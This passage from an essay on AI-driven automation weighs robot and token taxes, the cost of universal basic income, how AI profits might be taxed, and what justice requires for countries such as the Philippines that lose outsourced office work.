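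| Laid-off workers replace all of their wages | 70% | 70% |

The original example assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the market. Dropping this assumption changes little, because the last tasks a firm automates cost nearly as much to integrate as they save, so automating them adds hardly any profit for owners to spend.

Replacing workers' income changes much more. The economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed experienced Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs and found that they lost about a quarter of their earnings in the long term. On that evidence, the gap is 11 points rather than 31.5. If laid-off workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because each firm would get only a tenth of the extra spending.

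The more serious weakness is that the model covers a single market, and money that leaves it can be spent elsewhere. An owner who doesn't spend her profits on freight may spend them on a kitchen, or lend them to someone building a data centre. The 30 that a firm pays for AI is also somebody's income. If haulage companies lose sales and kitchen fitters gain them, the haulage companies have reason to complain, but the country as a whole isn't necessarily worse off.

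The example also assumes that a laid-off worker would have spent half her lost income with these ten firms, but hardly anyone spends half her income in one industry. The assumption is realistic only if the market includes most of the economy, and then the trap becomes a claim about recessions.

Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, makes a similar complaint about a popular scenario by the research firm Citrini, in which layoffs cause spending to collapse. He says the scenario leaves out what happens to demand when services become much cheaper. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that they measure money, so they understate the gain when each dollar buys more.

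Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, apply the same idea to a whole economy. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners of capital save much of their income. Automation shifts income from workers to owners, so total spending falls and companies invest less. The economy slumps if the government and central bank do nothing, but it booms if the central bank cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed.

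The central bank faces two difficulties. Early on, firms need fewer workers, so full employment requires lower wages after inflation. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so the central bank must accept more inflation. Later, spending could be too weak to sustain full employment even with an interest rate of zero. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which lowers companies' costs and raises workers' incomes.

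In the ten-firm example, a subsidy of 31.5 for every task that people still did would reduce automation to 35%, as the tax would. But the tax would raise an average of about 11 per task across all tasks, while the subsidy would cost about 20.

Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump, and there is little sign of one with unemployment at 4%. Falk and Tsoukalas say layoffs haven't yet reached the scale their model requires. The trap is therefore a poor reason for a permanent tax while central banks can still cut interest rates. It would be a much better reason if rates were stuck at zero, or if profits fell during mass layoffs in industries with many small firms, which is the test Falk and Tsoukalas suggest.

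### Taxing robots to narrow pay gaps

An older argument for taxing robots doesn't depend on a slump. Economists usually advise governments against taxing the machines that companies use, because the tax makes companies produce less with the same resources. It is normally better to tax people's income or spending instead. A Brookings article similarly distinguishes AI services that people buy for themselves from AI that companies use to produce other things.

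The advice assumes that the government can redistribute well afterwards. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) examines what to do when it can't. The paper divides workers into those in routine jobs, whom robots replace, and those in other jobs, whom robots help. An income tax high enough to close the pay gap between the two groups would discourage work. A robot tax keeps the gap from growing as wide.

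"Should Robots Be Taxed?" (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) finds that the government should tax robots only while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still working. After those workers retire, the best rate is zero, because young people will have trained for other jobs. A lasting tax would encourage them to enter an occupation that robots were about to take over. This argument is convincing if there are other jobs to train for, but young people choosing a career in 2026 can't be sure which jobs AI will leave.

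Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) that the best tax on robots in the United States would be between 1% and 3.7% of their value. They also found that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality rises, because it depends on how much one more robot would harm low-paid workers, not on the harm robots have already done. Falk and Tsoukalas's tax of 31.5 on AI that costs 30 is a rate of 105%. The difference comes mostly from the missing spending, so anyone who thinks the central bank can replace that spending should want a much smaller tax.

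### What a brake would tax

Taxing automated tasks requires defining them. If the freight company fires its dispatcher and buys software to do her job, it has clearly automated some tasks. But if it opened last year and never hired a dispatcher, nobody lost a job. If it keeps her and the software drafts her routes, she may do a third of what she did before, or the same work for three times as many drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes one sceptic who asks, "What counts as one robot?", and raises the same doubt about what counts as one token.

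Lawmakers may tax something easier to count. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, the House bill that would fund jobs in housing and care, would charge major AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was greater. Those rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5%. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, says that the bill taxes uses of AI "especially when they lead to job cuts", according to Thomson Reuters. But the tax would not distinguish between a nurse using AI to check a dose and a company using it to replace its call centre.

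At its starting rates, the bill would barely slow automation. If AI companies passed on the whole 3%, the price of an automated task in the example would rise from 30 to 30.9, and the share that firms automate would fall from 66.5% to 65.6%. Higher rates would apply only after many people had lost their jobs, when companies would already have paid to install the software and would have little reason to remove it.

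A stronger tax would give companies more reason to avoid it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that if the government taxed only the AI that companies buy, some would build their own, so it might need to tax data centres as well. Foreign companies are harder to tax. An American haulage company paying the full 31.5 would spend 61.5 on each task that a Canadian rival automated for 30. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest an agreement between countries or a border charge like those some governments have adopted for carbon. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns that taxing computing power would slow innovation and make the United States less competitive. A large tax probably would, and it would also hold back AI that helps workers, which runs on the same chips as AI that replaces them.

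### Who should wait?

The basic case for sharing the proceeds afterwards, as Korinek (2021) states it, is that the winners from a labour-saving technology gain more than the losers lose, so in principle the winners can compensate the losers and everyone can be better off. He warns that uncompensated losers will oppose the technology. He also argues that people would have insured themselves against such losses if they could have done so before they knew whose job was at risk. Rawls's veil of ignorance leads to much the same conclusion.

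Suppose the dispatcher earns 100 and software could replace her for 30. If she finds another job that pays 60, she loses 40. The company could give her 40 from its saving of 70 and still be 30 better off. As long as somebody paid her, stopping the software would be wasteful. But if she finds no other work, she loses 100, and the saving of 70 can't make up for that unless she values her free time at 30 or more. If she misses her work as much as the people of Marienthal did, keeping her would be cheaper than replacing her and compensating her fully.

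In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering is worth more when the safety net works badly. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first and then fall, at which point governments should rely more on redistribution. The dispatcher's case fits this pattern. If the software cost 1 instead of 30, replacing her would free 99, nearly enough to pay her whole wage, and keeping her in the job would waste that money. Korinek and Stiglitz think that steering should by then aim at technology that improves people's lives, whether or not it makes their labour more productive.

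Slowing automation also delays its benefits to other people. Acemoglu and colleagues, who want to steer technology, point out that measuring blood sugar used to take an expert, and that people with diabetes can now do it cheaply themselves. A tax on automation that protected the experts' work would have harmed patients. Rawls's difference principle wouldn't always favour the displaced worker, because the worst-off person affected may be someone who can't afford a doctor.

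The harm from slowing automation also depends on which technology is delayed. If a tax delays routing software for five years, shippers pay a little more for freight, and the government could compensate them later. If it delays software that finds tumours where there are too few radiologists, some patients will die, and nobody can compensate them. To slow automation fairly, a government would have to exempt such uses, even if some radiologists lost their jobs as a result.

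The dispatcher learned her job when it was a sensible choice. Guerreiro and colleagues' temporary tax would protect people like her until they retired, while younger people would be expected to choose other work. A ban on layoffs would also protect her, but it would not help a 22-year-old the company has not hired, and it might make the company less willing to hire him.

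## Paying for the proposals at home and across borders

If a government lets the freight company replace its dispatcher, it has to collect some of the saving before it can pay her. Paying everyone looks very expensive. The United States had 269,763,509 residents aged 18 or over in July 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026). Giving each of them $10,000 a year would cost $2.7 trillion, about 9% of GDP. Dynan and colleagues estimate that giving $15,000 to every person, including children, would cost more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

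### Gross and net cost

Those figures are gross costs, the sum of all the payments. Most recipients would also help to fund the payments. Suppose the government taxed each adult's income at an extra 25%, up to a maximum of $10,000. A cook who earns $20,000 would get $10,000 and pay $5,000, so she would cost other taxpayers $5,000. An accountant who earns $60,000 would get $10,000 and pay it all back, but the $10,000 she received would still count in full towards the gross cost.

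The net cost is the total cost minus the tax that people pay towards their own payments. If the government took back 25% of income, the net cost would be about $380 billion, based on the Census Bureau's figures for household incomes in 2024. The other $2.3 trillion would go to households and come back from the same households as tax. Taking back 50% of income would reduce the net cost to about $145 billion. Both estimates are somewhat low, because they treat every household in an income band as if it had the band's average size and income.

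The smaller net cost comes with a higher tax rate on extra earnings. American workers already pay a 7.65% payroll tax on their wages. Counting only that tax and the new one, a part-time cleaner who earns $15,000 would keep about 42 cents of each extra dollar at a 50% rate, compared with 67 cents at 25%. Supporters of UBI who quote a low net cost should also say how fast the payment disappears as people earn more.

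The net cost also depends on people having incomes to tax. If the accountant loses her job to AI and doesn't find another, she stops paying anything back and adds $10,000 to the net cost. Ten million people like her would add $100 billion. Under full automation, almost everyone without capital would be in her position, and the net cost would rise towards the gross cost.

Other proposals get more expensive as automation spreads too.

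| Proposal | Example | Yearly cost | If AI replaces many more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | $10,000 for every US adult | $2.7 trillion gross, about $0.4 trillion net | Net cost rises towards $2.7 trillion |
| Job guarantee | 5 million jobs at $25 an hour | $260 billion in wages | 50 million jobs would cost $2.6 trillion |
| Wage subsidy | $6 an hour for 5 million full-time workers | $62 billion | At $19 an hour, $198 billion |
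| Free services | Comprehensive social care in Britain | About £6 billion extra | Depends on whether machines can do the caring |
| Capital stakes | The Sanders fund | No yearly tax, but present owners lose half their shares | Dividends rise if the companies it owns profit |

Gelbwaser and colleagues, who want households to save more, suggest a cheaper form of help for countries where households already save a lot. If the government announced a long spell of high unemployment, people could withdraw perhaps a third of their savings early. This would help the accountant until she had spent the money.

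### What becomes scarce

Whether the funding lasts depends on what the government taxes. In Growiec and colleagues' production function, neither physical capital nor the instructions that direct it can easily replace the other. Suppose a town has 100 machines, each needing one hour of instructions to make one unit of goods. If people can supply only 60 hours, 40 machines stand idle. Another hour of human work would add a unit of goods, while another machine would add nothing, so people can ask for high pay.

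If AI then supplies 1,000 more hours of instructions, the town makes 100 units and can't make more without another machine. Extra instructions are now worthless, whether they come from people or software, and the owners of the machines can take nearly all the income. Growiec and colleagues' function is less rigid than this example, but it gives the same result in the long run.

| | What is scarce in the long run | Share of income to physical capital | Share to human work | Share to AI software |
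|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Human thinking | Steady, below 100% | The rest | Near zero |
| Partial automation | Human work on the tasks AI can't do | Steady, below 100% | The rest | Near zero |
| Full automation | Chips, robots and other machines | Near 100% | Near zero | Near zero |

This is why they favour universal basic capital, or a basic income funded by taxes on capital. Either one gives people a share of the income that is growing. They also want to index the basic income to capital income. Suppose capital income starts at $10 trillion and grows 10% a year after inflation, and 27% of it is enough at first to pay every adult $10,000. If the payment stays at $10,000, it will take only 4% of capital income after 20 years. If the government keeps paying out 27%, each adult will get about $67,000 by then.

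### Does an equal payment reduce inequality by itself?

Growiec and colleagues state that a UBI alone is neutral for inequality, because adding the same amount to everyone's income leaves the variance unchanged. That is true of the ordinary variance, which depends on the dollar gaps between incomes. But their measure first divides each income by the average, which the payment raises, so measured inequality falls.

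If two people with incomes of $20,000 and $100,000 each receive $20,000, the gap between them is still $80,000, but the ratio of their incomes falls from five to three. The variance divided by the square of the mean falls from 0.44 to 0.25, and the Gini coefficient from 0.33 to 0.25. In a footnote, they concede that the Gini coefficient changes "slightly", which is right only for small payments.

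The mistake doesn't damage their main argument, which is that the effect of a UBI depends on how the government pays for it. If the government printed the $40,000 and the economy produced no more goods, prices would rise by a third. The two people could then buy what $30,000 and $90,000 bought before. A 25% tax on both incomes, shared equally, would have the same effect.

### Why a tax on AI use may fade

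A token tax is a tax on the use of AI models. In Growiec and colleagues' model, it eventually raises almost nothing relative to the economy, because AI software's share of income shrinks. For example, a 20% tax on AI services would raise 2% of national income if those services earned 10% of it, but only 0.2% if their share fell to 1%. AI's share might rise sharply before it fell, so the tax could pay for several years of retraining, but it would be a poor way to fund a lifelong income.

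*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* reaches a different conclusion about AI companies' profits because it assumes the companies can keep charging far more than their costs. Under that assumption, they keep a quarter of the value that office work and AI produce together, or about 13% of the economy's output, every year. If competition keeps prices close to costs, Growiec and colleagues are probably right. If two or three companies control the best models, their profits could remain a good source of tax revenue. Leading AI companies have mostly made losses so far, so nobody can tell yet which will happen.

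Even then, tokens would be an awkward unit to tax. The critic Dave Friedman objects that providers decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing less work. Prices per token have also been falling by a factor of about 200 a year. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10, but after a year of that decline the price would be $0.05 and the tax would add 2,000%. A tax on AI revenue avoids both problems.

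Land and energy are harder to hide or move. But natural resources earn less than 5% of national income, so even a 100% tax on those earnings would raise at most about $1.5 trillion a year in the United States, a little over half the gross cost of the $10,000 payment. Consumption taxes could raise more while people still buy most of what the economy produces. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Growiec and colleagues survey, favour consumption taxes for the transition. They warn that these taxes would fail if AI systems used much of the output for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more AI. The government would then have to tax capital directly.

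### How far AI's profits would go

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates how productive AI must be to fund a UBI without new taxes. Paying each American adult $12,000 a year would take about 11% of GDP. Nayebi assumes that machines do 42% of all tasks, that no new kinds of job appear, and that the government receives 14.5% of AI's profits, roughly the share it now collects from companies. Under these assumptions, AI must be five to six times as productive as earlier automation on those tasks. It would reach that level by about 2028 if its productivity doubled every year from 2025, or by about 2052 if it doubled every ten years.

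Nayebi also subtracts operating costs, which makes the threshold less reassuring. These costs might take 60% of AI's gross income. The government would then get 14.5% of the remaining 40%, or 5.8 cents of every dollar. To collect 11% of GDP, it would need AI to earn about 1.9 times GDP. Owners of capital can't earn more than the economy produces, so with costs that high, no increase in productivity could fund the payment at today's tax share.

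Nayebi finds that raising the public's share to a third would halve the threshold. If operating costs also fell to 50% of revenue, the government would get nearly 17 cents of each dollar AI earned, and AI would have to earn 66% of GDP to fund the UBI. That is at least possible, but it would take a large tax increase and an economy in which most income went to capital. Nayebi also finds that a monopoly would make the UBI easier to fund because it earns higher profits, but the people who received the payments would be paying the monopoly's prices.

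Dynan and colleagues model four scenarios for how AI would affect the US budget under current law. Without the extra growth from AI, federal debt would rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality grows | 0.5 points | The top fifth | 126% |
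| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | The top fifth | About 126% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126% |

The last scenario boosts growth twice as much as the second, yet debt ends up the same. Dynan and colleagues assume the government would collect about 15% of the extra income from capital, compared with 25.9% of the top fifth's income generally. If workers in the top fifth shared the gains with owners, debt would fall to 81% of GDP, so the lighter tax on capital adds 45% of GDP to the debt over three decades.

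Most of the improvement would also come from spending growing more slowly than the economy, which accounts for 30 of the 39 points by which debt falls in the first scenario. Retired people's benefits, for example, rise with prices rather than wages. If Congress let benefits and public services keep pace with the economy, much of the gain would disappear, leaving no spare money for a UBI.

A higher tax on the new income could eventually pay for a basic income. After 30 years of the capital-wins scenario, the economy would be 35% larger than otherwise, a gain of about $10.5 trillion a year in an economy of today's size. A 15% tax on that gain would raise $1.6 trillion, and a 25.9% tax would raise $2.7 trillion, the gross cost of giving every adult $10,000. Dynan and colleagues warn that higher rates would reduce saving and investment and that capital can move abroad, so actual revenue would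 be lower.

A wealth tax takes a share of what people own, whether or not it earned anything that year. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, an annual tax of 1% cuts the Gini coefficient for wealth from 0.63 to 0.19, and a tax of 2% cuts it to 0.15. Higher rates add little, and at 5% households have moved about 7.6% of their wealth abroad. Real taxes would do less, because in the model the state takes shares at their book value and nobody has to sell in a hurry. In practice, the owner of a private company might struggle to find a buyer for 2% of it every year. In the United States, it is also unclear whether the Constitution allows the federal government to tax wealth.

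### Countries that buy their AI from abroad

Many governments would have much less to tax, because the AI's owners would live abroad. Suppose a British haulage company makes a profit of £1 million and then starts paying an American company £300,000 a year for dispatching software. The fee is a business cost, so Britain now taxes a profit of £700,000 plus whatever the company saves on wages. At a 25% rate, the fee alone reduces corporation tax by £75,000. Britain also loses the income tax paid by the dispatchers the software replaces.

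*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* compares what different taxes would collect from a foreign owner. The fees equal about 13% of the country's output.

| Policy | Revenue from capital, as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners own in the end |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI earnings in the country | 3.7% | 51% |
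| 30% tax on fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

A robot tax is easy to collect because the robots are inside the country, but the biggest profits come from the software. A levy on local AI earnings would reach those profits. In the example, the levy would take £30,000 of the haulage company's £300,000 fee. The 30% tax would take £90,000, but tax treaties usually cap such charges well below that rate. The United States has also objected to levies on its technology companies.

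Foreign owners end up with so much because they use their fees to buy British companies. The model exaggerates this because it leaves out trade in goods, so the owners have nothing else to spend the fees on. In reality, they would spend some of the money on British exports. But even if they bought fewer companies, it would matter, since the dividends from those companies would leave the country too.

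In a country that owns its AI, such as the United States, the profits stay in the country and go mostly to people who already own capital. In the model, the Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.60 there and 0.54 in the importing country. Growiec and colleagues likewise argue that foreign ownership can lower income inequality inside a country, because the richest owners don't appear in its statistics, but only by making the country poorer.

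The two kinds of country therefore need different taxes. The United States can tax its residents' dividends and wealth, but if it taxes its own AI companies too heavily, customers may switch to foreign ones. That is less of a worry for Britain, because a levy on AI earnings would fall on American and Chinese suppliers alike. But a British tax on residents' wealth wouldn't reach an owner in California. Britain could start a public fund to buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's fund does, but it would have to pay for them.

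### Countries that sell office work

A levy on local AI earnings would not help a country that loses its foreign customers to AI. In the Philippines, call centres and other outsourced office work employ about 1.8 million people and earn roughly $38 billion a year. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with AI, the bank uses the software in the United States and pays an American company for it. The Philippines can't tax that fee, and it loses the income tax that the call-centre workers used to pay. Neither an American UBI nor the Sanders fund would pay those workers anything.

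Many philosophers think justice requires no more than that. Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that people owe each other a fair distribution of income only if they live under the same state, which forces them all to obey its laws. Rawls thought rich countries must help poor ones until they can run decent institutions, but he didn't apply the difference principle to the whole world. On either view, Americans would owe the Manila workers relief from severe poverty, but no share of the profits from AI.

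Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, disagree. They point out that poorer countries supply much of the labour and many of the minerals behind AI but may miss out on its benefits. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who argues that rich countries are connected to the world's poor by a shared history that includes colonialism, by dependence on the same natural resources, and by an economic order that sustains inequality. They also use Martha Nussbaum's principles, which would require rich countries to give a substantial part of their GDP to poorer ones and multinational companies to promote people's capabilities wherever they operate.

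Pogge's argument is strongest where rich countries' rules cause the harm. The bank has no duty to keep buying calls from Manila, just as a customer has no duty to keep using the same hairdresser. But patents, copyright and trade secrets stop a Philippine company from copying the bank's software and selling the service itself, and rich countries did the most to write such protections into trade agreements. Anyone can download some capable models, which weakens the complaint, but a Philippine company would still need chips to run them.

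Several arguments for sharing AI's gains at home also apply across borders. Paine thought the earth belonged to the whole human race. If recordings of calls in Manila helped train the software, the workers there have the same kind of claim as the dispatcher. Nagel's view avoids this difficulty, but only by basing the duty to share on living under the same laws rather than on who helped create the wealth.

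Compensation would be cheap for the country that gained. If the Philippines lost half its earnings from outsourced office work, replacing them would cost $19 billion a year, about 0.7% of the gross cost of the American payment. The Philippines couldn't easily replace the money on its own. A fund that paid out 3% a year would need about $630 billion to cover the loss, more than the country produces in a year.

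Full automation would raise the same problem almost everywhere, and Growiec and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that the world would then need a global UBI. Paying all 8.2 billion people $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, would cost about $9 trillion a year, or roughly 8% of world output. No existing body could collect that money. The countries where the owners live would have to tax them and agree to send the money abroad, and Americans who had lost their jobs might vote against sending it.
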